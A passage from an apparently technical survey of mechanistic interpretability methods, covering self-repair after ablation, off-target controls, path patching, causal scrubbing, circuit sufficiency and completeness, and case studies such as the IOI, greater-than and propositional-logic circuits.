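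In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for the ablation of an attention layer. Khemais points out that an importance score from such an ablation reflects the repair as much as the layer's own role. Rushing and Nanda studied this more systematically in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). Besides the change in normalisation scale described earlier, they found late MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

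In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backups contribute. When they ablated the three name movers on their own IOI prompts, the logit difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57. When they ablated the eight backups as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Their method ranks every other head $u$ by how much its importance grows once a set $S$ of heads is missing:

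$$\text{growth}_u = \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ without } S \;-\; \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ with } S$$

In the capped network above, ablating C lowers the output from 5 to 4 when A is present, and from 3 to 0 after A is removed. The effect of ablating C grows from 1 to 3, so C scores 2. Gong and colleagues measure effects on the whole output distribution, so they don't need to know which answer is right.

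A documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score based on the intact model alone. But other heads also ranked near the top. Only 8 of the 141 candidates were documented backups, and the average precision was 0.557, where 1 would mean that all eight came first. The other highly ranked heads could be errors or backups that earlier work missed.

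Gong and colleagues also ablated the name movers while freezing the selected heads at their intact outputs. The logit difference fell sharply, so those heads' response to the ablation accounted for much of the repair.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that compensating components are already active before an ablation and work against the component that the researcher ablates, rather than becoming active only when it fails, as the word "backup" suggests. The experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict.

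The researchers set these neurons to a series of doses $\lambda$. A dose of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0 puts them midway between their values for the true and false versions of the statement, and −1 gives them the value from the opposite version. They then measured how much each later direction $r$ contributed to the verdict, and fitted a line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

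Suppose $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$. The direction contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 at a dose of 0. It follows the same rule at every dose, but a researcher who measured only these two points might think it had switched on. If it had, its contribution would have stayed flat as the dose fell and then jumped.

Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the neurons. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the edit could reach followed the rule, and all seven were of the opposing kind. This is good evidence for a gradual response in these cases, though other smooth curves might fit as well. The researchers chose the directions in the true-or-false task by the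 words those directions promote or suppress, so the proportion of opposing directions may differ elsewhere.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As the researchers ablated ten retrieval heads one by one, the backup heads contributed more and more. Meanwhile, the copy-suppression heads, which work against copying a token, weakened until their suppression had almost disappeared.

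The researchers then compared full ablation with a narrower cut that removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads responded to the narrow cut. The backup heads contributed more after the full ablation but the same or slightly less after the narrow cut, so they must have responded to something else that the full ablation changed, such as the output of a component in between. The narrow cut alone would not have revealed their response.

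A small change in the output therefore doesn't show that an edit left every reader undisturbed. If Gong and colleagues had recorded only the fall of 0.28, the name movers would have seemed almost irrelevant, and the changes in other heads would have gone unnoticed. Similarly, an edit meant for the query of 9.9 might cause off-target damage to another name mover, and a backup head might hide that damage.

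### Removed directions that later layers write back

A later layer can also undo an ablation by writing along the direction that the researcher removed. Removing a direction $u$ of length 1 clears only what the stream contains at that moment. If the researcher does it just before layer $\ell$, the component along $u$ at a later layer $L$ is

$$u \cdot h^{(L)} = \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} u\cdot\big(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\big)$$

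where $a^{(k)}$ is the combined output of the heads in layer $k$ and $m^{(k)}$ is the output of its MLP.

Suppose the state is $(2, 1)$ and the edit deletes the first entry, leaving $(0, 1)$. A later neuron reads the second entry and adds twice its value to the first, which makes the state $(2, 1)$ again. Without the edit, the state would have become $(4, 1)$, so a reader of the first entry now receives half its usual signal. The neuron writes the same amount in both runs, so it isn't compensating. Writing more after the deletion would have been self-repair. We can distinguish the two cases by comparing what later components write along $u$ with and without the edit.

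Some researchers remove the direction at every layer to prevent this. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, did so in the 80-layer model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, citing earlier work by Arditi and colleagues. The study used requests that mildly conflict with common values, such as writing a message with an unkind premise. The model answered some requests and asked a clarifying question about others. Jalal-Kamali used half of the requests to compute the direction, which was the difference between the average layer 40 states for these two groups, and tested it on the other half. Removing it from all 80 layers reduced clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the halves were swapped.

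These effects are large, but the edit has a wide scope. In GPT-2 small, removing a direction before every layer and before the unembedding would reach all 445 readers, while an edit just before layer 9 reaches 112. Removing it everywhere would also affect layers before the one where the researcher found the direction, and the direction may carry different information in those earlier layers. The result is evidence that the model depends on the direction somewhere, but it doesn't identify the layer or route that uses it.

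A claim about one head needs only a narrower edit. If the researcher removes $u$ from the input to head 9.9's query map, no component can write it back before the head reads it. When an edit to the stream at a single layer has no effect, measuring $u\cdot h$ at later layers shows whether the direction returned before the relevant reader ran.

### Controls for off-target effects

An edit can change the output because it removed specific information or because it disturbed the model in general. To separate these explanations, Jalal-Kamali also removed a random direction at all 80 layers as a control. The model asked a clarifying question in 19 and 23 of 50 cases, close to the original 21 and 23, but the wording changed in 42 and 44 of the 50 responses. This is good evidence that the fitted direction has a specific effect on clarifying questions. It also shows that a behaviour can persist when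 an edit changes the wording of most responses.

The random direction had the same length as the fitted one, but removing it probably changed the state much less. At layer 40, the state has 8,192 entries and a typical length of about 12, so its component along a random direction is typically about $12/\sqrt{8192} \approx 0.13$. If the component along the fitted direction were 2, the real edit would be about 15 times as large as the control. A control matched for size subtracts a random vector as long as the one that the real edit removed:

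$$\delta_{\text{control}} = -\lVert P h\rVert\, w$$

where $P$ projects onto the removed subspace and $w$ is a random direction of length 1. When the real edit removes several dimensions, $w$ should come from a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

Two changes of the same length can still affect later layers by different amounts. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control for their ablations. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in the output distribution. When they ablated these sets instead, their method ranked a documented backup above another head only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. So the backups stood out when the name movers were missing, but not after a disturbance of similar size elsewhere.

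Running the same edit on unrelated text tests whether the model uses the direction for other purposes. For the signal that steers the name movers, the unrelated text could be ordinary prose in which no name repeats. If removing the direction raises the loss more than a random control of the same size does, other computations probably depend on it. The results should be broken down by kind of token, because an average can hide damage to a few tokens, as the position experiment shows. Even if the edit has no effect on unrelated text, it could still have an off-target effect on the IOI prompts themselves, where a negative name mover might read the same signal.

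Detecting that kind of effect requires measurements at each reader. For reader $j$, the relative change in what it receives is

$$r_j = \frac{\lVert W_j\,(h_j' - h_j)\rVert}{\lVert W_j\,h_j\rVert}$$

where $h_j$ and $h_j'$ are the normalised states that enter it without and with the edit. Measured with all intervening components frozen, $r_j$ shows how strongly the reader responds to the edit itself. Measured with them recomputed, it also includes changes that reach the reader through other components. Comparing both values with those from a random edit of the same size shows which readers respond unusually strongly.

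A large $r_j$ doesn't mean that the reader affected the answer. To test whether it did, the researcher can freeze the most disturbed readers and repeat the edited run. If the output moves back towards its base value, those readers carried part of the edit's effect. If it moves further away, they were compensating for the edit. If it stays the same, they may have no influence on this output, or other components may have taken over from them. The researcher can check for such a takeover by freezing larger groups.

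## Choosing what a circuit claim covers and testing it

Whether an edit's effect on a reader counts as off-target depends on what the researcher set out to show. If the claim is that the state at END determines the answer, it covers every reader of that state. If the claim is that name mover 9.9 uses that state to set its attention, it covers only one reader, and effects through the other 111 are off-target. Six choices determine the scope of such a claim.

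| Choice | Example | What the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Name mover 9.9 | All other heads and MLPs |
| Route | Its query | Its keys and values |
| Token positions | Attention from END to IO and S1 | Attention from other positions |
| Inputs | IOI prompts with the indirect object first | The other name order; ordinary text |
| Comparison inputs | The same prompts with the other name at S2 | Anything the two prompts share |
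| Outcome | The logit difference between the two names | Effects on other tokens |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues include the set of inputs in their definition of a behaviour, because a component can do one thing on a narrow set of prompts and something different on other text. A result on one set is therefore not evidence about a wider one.

### Comparison inputs

The donor prompt determines which information an experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The table lists the three names in each donor prompt in the order they appear.

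| Names in the donor prompt | What a patch can detect |
|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Alice | Which names appear |
| John, Mary, Mary | Which name is the indirect object, and its position |
| Mary, John, Mary | Which name is the indirect object, but not its position |
| John, Mary, Alice | Whether a name repeats at all |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All of the above |

They recommend small differences for exploration, because these help narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend donor prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. The researcher then replaces all components outside the circuit and checks that the behaviour survives.

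An experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows how much this choice matters. After a prompt such as "The organization estimates that 40-", GPT-2 small usually continues with a larger number. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on either a prompt containing a different number or the original prompt with random noise added to its embeddings. For head 5.6, the probability that the next token was a number fell from 88.1% to 82.5% with the noise, but only to 88.0% with the different number. Head 6.1 behaved similarly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that these heads help the model recognise that a number came before the hyphen. If so, the heads belong in a claim about why the model produces a number, but not in one about which number it produces.

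### Hypotheses as sets of paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turn their method of giving each path its own copy of the input into a general test. A hypothesis consists of a graph of the model's computation, a set of paths that the researcher considers important, a distribution of base and donor inputs, and a measure $D$ of how much two outputs differ. The researcher feeds the base input $x$ to the important paths and the donor input $x'$ to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay as it was. The share of the effect that the hypothesis explains is

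$$\text{explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(G(x),\,G_{\mathcal P}(x,x')\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(G(x),\,G(x')\big)\big]}$$

where $G(x)$ is the model's normal output and $G_{\mathcal P}(x,x')$ is the output when only the paths in $\mathcal P$ receive the base input. A value of 100% means that the replacements changed nothing. A value of 0% means that the hypothesis does no better than the claim that no path matters, and negative values are possible.

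The result depends on whether the researcher averages before or after comparing the outputs. Suppose the replacements raise the loss by 0.5 on half of the prompts and lower it by 0.5 on the rest. The average size of the change is 0.5, but the average loss stays the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues compared averages when they tested the IOI circuit, so errors could cancel. Cancellation is sometimes useful. In a study of how a model compares the sizes of animals, for example, mixing questions about the bigger animal with questions about the smaller one cancels out the model's general bias toward common words.

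Their main example is the induction head, which continues repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head attends to "athan", the token that followed the earlier "N", and copies it. In the simplest account, a previous-token head in an earlier layer has marked "athan" as following "N". The induction head's query then depends only on the current token, its key only on that mark, and its value only on the token it copies.

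Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this account on web text, in a two-layer model with no MLPs and two induction heads. They left every path that bypasses those two heads at its base value, so the percentages describe only the two heads' effect on the loss. Simplifying only the values explained 64.1% of that effect, compared with 48.7% for only the queries and 53.3% for only the keys. Simplifying all three together explained 28.2%, so a researcher who had only tested each route separately would have been too optimistic about the full account. They then widened the hypothesis step by step.

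| Paths in the hypothesis | Explained |
|---|---|
| The simplest account | 28.2% |
| The same tokens, also through other heads in the first layer | 48.6% |
| Up to three recent tokens in queries and keys | 55.2% |
| The attended token itself, in the keys of one induction head | 73.5% |

The last change came from looking at individual tokens where the edited model's loss differed from the original's. One of the induction heads, 1.5, also seemed to copy earlier words whether or not the preceding text matched. Before this change, the unexplained difference was 24% of the baseline on tokens where induction helps, but 54% on tokens where repeating any earlier word helps.

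A lower loss on a token isn't necessarily a success. In an article that mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival", the original model predicted "Folk" after the second "Newport". The edited model was worse at induction, so it had a lower loss on "Jazz". The test correctly counts this improvement as a failure to reproduce the original model.

### Claims about what a component represents

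A path hypothesis identifies the paths that produce a behaviour, but not the information they carry. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also tests claims about that information. The researcher specifies which property of the input each component represents, then replaces the component's output with its output on another input that has the same value of that property. If the component represents nothing else that matters, the replacement should have no effect.

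Suppose the claim is that the S-inhibition heads represent only whether the repeated name came first or second. To test it, a researcher could replace these heads' outputs with their outputs on a prompt about different people in a different place, as long as the repeated name had the same position. The claim would probably fail in part, because Wang and colleagues found that the signal also depends on the name's identity. In a complete test, the researcher makes such replacements throughout the model at once and can take the values of components outside the hypothesis from any input.

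A claim that a head represents the entire prompt would trivially pass a replacement test, because the only matching input would be the prompt itself and the replacement would change nothing. Passing is informative only when the claimed property leaves out much of the information in the prompt.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a special case of causal scrubbing in which the researcher makes no claim about which inputs are interchangeable. Path patching needs only two inputs per test, while causal scrubbing generally needs more.

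### Necessity, sufficiency, completeness and minimality

Let $F(C)$ be the average outcome, such as the logit difference, when the components in $C$ work normally and the researcher replaces the outputs of all the others. $M$ is the set of all components, and $M \setminus C$ is the model without the circuit.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Necessity | $F(M \setminus C)$ is far below $F(M)$ |
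| Sufficiency, or faithfulness | $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$ |
| Completeness | For every part $K$ of the circuit, $F(C \setminus K)$ is close to $F(M \setminus K)$ |
| Minimality | For every component $v$ in the circuit, there is a set $K$ of other circuit components such that removing $v$ after $K$ clearly changes $F$ |

Completeness requires the circuit to respond to damage as the whole model does. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a majority vote to explain why sufficiency doesn't guarantee it. Suppose five identical components vote for the right answer, and replacing a component makes it vote for the wrong one. A circuit of components 1, 2 and 3 is sufficient, because it still wins three to two when the other two are replaced. It is also necessary, because replacing all three makes the vote go the wrong way.

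But this circuit is not complete, because it leaves out the model's redundancy. If the researcher replaces component 1 in the whole model, the right answer still wins four to one. In the circuit, where components 4 and 5 are already replaced, the same edit makes the right answer lose two to three.

The set of all five components is complete. It also passes the minimality test in the table, because once components 1 and 2 are gone, replacing any one of the others loses the vote. Under a stricter standard, researchers would reject any circuit with a component they can remove without harm, and would choose the set of three instead. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically claim only to have found a sufficient circuit, not the smallest possible one.

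Checking completeness takes a lot of compute. A circuit of 26 heads, like the one for IOI, has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can test only a small sample of them.

### Why one direction of patching can miss a component

Redundancy also affects experiments on single components. The earlier example, in which component C needed the right input from both A and B, is an AND arrangement. In an OR arrangement, either input is enough. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches A, B or both.

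| Arrangement | Patched | Successful state into a failing run | Failing state into a successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | A or B alone | Still fails | Breaks |
| AND | A and B | Recovers | Breaks |
| OR | A or B alone | Recovers | Still succeeds |
| OR | A and B | Recovers | Breaks |

Patching successful states into a failing run misses A and B in the AND arrangement, and patching failing states into a successful run misses them in the OR arrangement. Running both tests on each component finds all of them in these two cases. In larger arrangements, a researcher may have to patch groups of components together.

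Name movers and their backups resemble an OR arrangement, but the compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that later components restored about 70% of a lost effect, which would leave about 30% for a single ablation to detect.

Restoring a late component can also make a circuit look smaller than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Patching the neuron's state from a successful run into a failing one is enough to restore the answer, because that state already includes the effect of the head's output. This shows that the neuron's state is sufficient at that point, but the model may still need the head to compute it.

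### Replacement values

In a keep-only test, the researcher tests whether a circuit is sufficient by keeping it and replacing everything else. The result can therefore depend heavily on the replacement values. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured this in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. The 46,080 components were individual MLP neurons and entries of the attention heads' values. For each prediction, Oskin selected the components that contributed most to the predicted token's logit, then either replaced them or kept them and replaced the rest.

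| Replacement value | Circuit replaced: prediction changes | Only circuit kept: prediction survives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Average over inputs | 74% | 5% |
| Value from another input | 75% | 3% |

The necessity results differ by only seven percentage points, because removing a large contribution hurts performance no matter what replaces it. The sufficiency results differ by thirty points, because most of what the model writes at a position pushes away from the predicted token, and setting the rest of the model to zero removes that effect.

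For example, suppose the circuit normally favours the right token by 8 and everything else opposes it by 6, so the token wins by 2. In a keep-only test, the circuit loses some of its own inputs and its contribution falls to 4. With zeros elsewhere, the token wins by 4, which is more than in the intact model. With values from another input that still oppose it by 6, it loses by 2. The 33% therefore makes the circuit look better than it is. But the 3% isn't a neutral measurement either, because the replacement values carry information about a different prompt.

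Oskin then searched for small sets of components that were sufficient under zero replacement, excluding the 12% of predictions for which the model gave the same token with no components kept. For 115 of the others, the search found sets with a median size of eight. Eight random components never reproduced the token, and the eight largest contributors did so only 7% of the time. A simpler search needed a median of 16 components under zero replacement and 18 when Oskin replaced the other components with a fitted linear approximation of what they normally pass on. Small sufficient sets therefore don't depend entirely on zero replacement.

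These sets are not unique. When the search started from random components, the set it found shared no members with the original set in a fifth of cases. This supports the claim that some small set is enough, but not that the model has one particular circuit for the token. Every step of the search also checked whether the model still gave the known answer, so the search can't predict which set the model will use on a new prompt. The search replaced components only at the position of the prediction, while the model processed the rest of the text normally.

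Small samples can also be misleading. Oskin compared a set of the largest contributors with a set of the same size that included the components supplying their inputs. On 28 predictions, the set with the suppliers preserved 54% and the set of largest contributors preserved 32%. On 150 predictions, the set of largest contributors did better, preserving 65% compared with 60%.

### The greater-than circuit

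Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied a circuit for completing prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. They measured the outcome as the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones, which averaged 81.7% in GPT-2 small. For the donor prompts, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01.

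The circuit consists of seven heads that carry the start year to the end of the prompt and four late MLPs that raise the probability of later years. When only the circuit's connections received the base prompt and everything else received the donor prompt, the outcome was 72.7%. In the reverse test, the outcome fell to −36.6%, so the circuit was largely sufficient and necessary.

Hanna and colleagues then traced how the seven heads get their information. Patching the heads' queries and keys reduced performance by 15%, while patching their values disrupted the circuit entirely, so they concentrated on the values. They kept the keys in the circuit because their sources were similar to those of the values, and set aside the queries' sources, which were different. In their final test, the queries received the full base prompt and the outcome was 71.5%. The claim covers how information about the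 year reaches the heads, but not how their queries are computed.

The donor prompts made this division more likely. Replacing 32 with 01 changes the year's value but not its position, so the heads can attend to the same place in both runs. The 15% may even be too high an estimate of the role of the queries and keys, because the heads attend less to the year when it ends in 01. A researcher would need donor prompts with the year in a different position to test whether the queries matter for locating it.

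Hanna and colleagues also varied the inputs. They kept only the original circuit and measured how much of the model's performance remained on three new kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| An event that started in one year and ended in another | 98.8% |
| A range of prices | 88.9% |
| A rising sequence of years | 67.8% |

Adding one MLP and two heads raised the last figure to 90.3%. The model also used the circuit where it shouldn't. When given an event's end year and asked for its start year, it still predicted a later year. But on prompts of the form "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeated the given year and relied on different components. The evidence supports a claim about several kinds of numerical range in text, which is broader than the original template but much narrower than greater-than comparison in general.

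The claim about location is also better supported than any claim about representation. The heads' outputs arranged the years in order, which could help the MLPs compare them. But when Hanna and colleagues removed all the year information that a linear probe could read from these outputs, the outcome fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

### The propositional-logic circuit

*A Implies B* (2024) describes a circuit for simple logic problems in larger models. A typical prompt contains the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", the facts that A and D are true and B is false, and a question about the truth value of C. The model answers with a short proof, so its first token should be "A". In the donor prompt, the question is about E instead, so the correct first token is "D".

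In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers identified 13 heads in four families, which find the relevant rule, carry it to the end of the prompt, process the facts, and choose the answer. To test whether these heads were sufficient, they ran the base prompt with all other heads frozen at their donor values. In the table, 1 is the model's normal preference for the base answer, and −1 is an equally strong preference for the donor answer.

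| Heads that work normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Circuit without the rule-finding heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Circuit without the rule-moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Circuit without the fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Circuit without the decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

Each family is therefore necessary within the circuit, although this doesn't show that each head is. The claim about positions is more specific for Mistral-7B, because nearly all its heads worked normally only at the one position where the researchers thought they mattered. The heads in Gemma-2-9B worked normally from the queried variable to the end of the prompt.

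The test is narrower than a reader might assume from the figure of 0.94. The MLPs were free to respond, because the researchers consider them part of the direct path between heads. The rules and facts come before the question, so the base and donor runs have identical states at those positions. Freezing a head there changes nothing and leaves all the model's earlier processing of the rules and facts intact.

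*A Implies B* defines a reasoning circuit to include only components that respond to the question and strongly affect the answer, explicitly leaving lower-level processing outside the claim. The researchers warn that replacing the lower layers' states with zeros or averages could break the circuit completely. Their result is good evidence that the 13 heads carry the information that depends on the question, but it doesn't show that those heads are enough to solve a logic problem.

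### A worked case

Suppose a researcher claims that a direction $u$ of length 1 makes head H attend from END to position $s$. The claim concerns H's query, and the outcomes are its attention to $s$ and the model's answer. The donor prompt is one on which H attends elsewhere. Leaving out normalisation, three edits can test the claim:

$$\text{QK route edit:}\quad q = W_Q\big(h + uu^{\top}(h^{\text{donor}} - h)\big)$$

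$$\text{Residual edit:}\quad h' = h + uu^{\top}(h^{\text{donor}} - h)$$

$$\text{Keep-only test:}\quad q = W_Q\big(h^{\text{donor}} + uu^{\top}(h - h^{\text{donor}})\big)$$

The QK route edit replaces only the component along $u$ in H's query input. The residual edit makes the same change to the stream before H's layer, where every later component can read it. The keep-only test gives H the donor state but keeps the base value of the component along $u$. It tests whether $u$ is sufficient for H's attention, not whether H is sufficient for the answer.

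The route edit and the keep-only test can give different results for the same direction. Suppose H splits its attention between $s$ and one other position. Replacing either $u$ or the rest of the query input lowers the score of $s$ relative to the other position by 3. The attention weights on $s$ then depend on the initial difference between the two scores.

| Initial lead of $s$ | Unedited | Only $u$ replaced | Only $u$ kept | Whole query replaced |
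|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

With a lead of 4, either part is enough to keep most of H's attention on $s$, as in an OR arrangement, but with a lead of 2, both parts are necessary, as in an AND arrangement. The direction contributes the same amount in both cases, so researchers should report the change in score as well as whether the attention moved.

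The next table gives the strongest claim that each combination of results supports. It applies when the component along $u$ differs between the two runs and a random edit of matching size doesn't have the same effects.

| QK route edit | Residual edit | Keep-only test | Strongest claim on these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and answer change | Answer changes; unrelated behaviour doesn't | H still attends to $s$ | In H's query, $u$ is necessary and sufficient for attention to $s$, which affects the answer |
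| Attention and answer change | Answer changes; unrelated behaviour breaks | H still attends to $s$ | The same claim about H, but the model also uses $u$ for other purposes |
| Attention and answer change | Answer changes | H attends elsewhere | H needs $u$ together with other information |
| Attention and answer change | Answer doesn't change | H still attends to $s$ | $u$ affects the answer through H, but other effects of the residual edit offset this |
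| Attention changes; answer doesn't | Answer doesn't change | H still attends to $s$ | $u$ directs H's attention, with no demonstrated effect on the answer |
| Neither changes | Answer changes | H still attends to $s$ | $u$ is one of several signals that can direct H; its effect on the answer needs another route |
| Neither changes | Answer changes | H attends elsewhere | The model uses $u$, but there is no evidence that H's query does |

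Suppose the route edit works but the residual edit breaks unrelated behaviour. In the IOI task, replacing $u$ in H's query might switch the answer from Mary to John and leave ordinary prose unaffected. The same replacement in the stream might also switch the name, but stop the model from closing quotation marks in other text. This failure rules out the broader claim that $u$ serves only to direct H's attention. It doesn't count against the claim about H, because the route edit changed H's query in the same way and the model still closed quotation marks. However, the name change after the residual edit is weak evidence about H, since other readers of $u$ may have contributed to it.

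The researcher can separate these contributions by repeating the residual edit while holding H's query at its unedited value. If the answer returns to Mary, the name switch depended on H's query. If the quotation marks still fail to close, that damage doesn't depend on H's query. If the route edit alone had broken the quotation marks, H would contribute to both behaviors, and the researcher would have to limit the claim about H's function to IOI prompts.

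### Narrow and broad claims

Researchers have to decide how much behaviour a claim should explain and how precisely it should identify the cause. A narrow claim is easier to contradict, and if it fails a test, researchers can see more clearly where to look next. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues could improve their account of induction because each version listed its paths. But their simplest version, though easy to understand, explained only 28.2% of what two heads did. A claim about one head's query may likewise be true but account for very little of the model's behaviour.

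Broad claims can be more useful for predicting and controlling a model. Variengien and Winsor replaced the whole state at the last token, and this worked across many models and tasks, although the components that responded to the edit varied from prompt to prompt. A claim about one head would have missed this regularity. But the success of such an edit doesn't identify the route or show what would happen if a researcher changed only one head.

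A high score can also come from parts of the model that the test leaves untouched. In the task with numbers before a hyphen, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recovered 98.0% of GPT-2 small's performance with eight of its 144 heads. They left all the MLPs outside the hypothesis, so the result shows that few heads matter but doesn't show that those eight perform the task on their own. Similarly, Darade and Thorat's circuit for extracting digits kept most of the accuracy but didn't explain how the output positions combine their inputs.

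Narrow and broad edits are most informative together. If the residual edit lowers the logit difference by 4 and the route edit lowers it by 1, editing H's query alone reproduces a quarter of the effect. H may still use $u$, but most of the effect needs another explanation. The researcher can then extend the route edit to more readers, one group at a time, until it reproduces the residual edit's effect.
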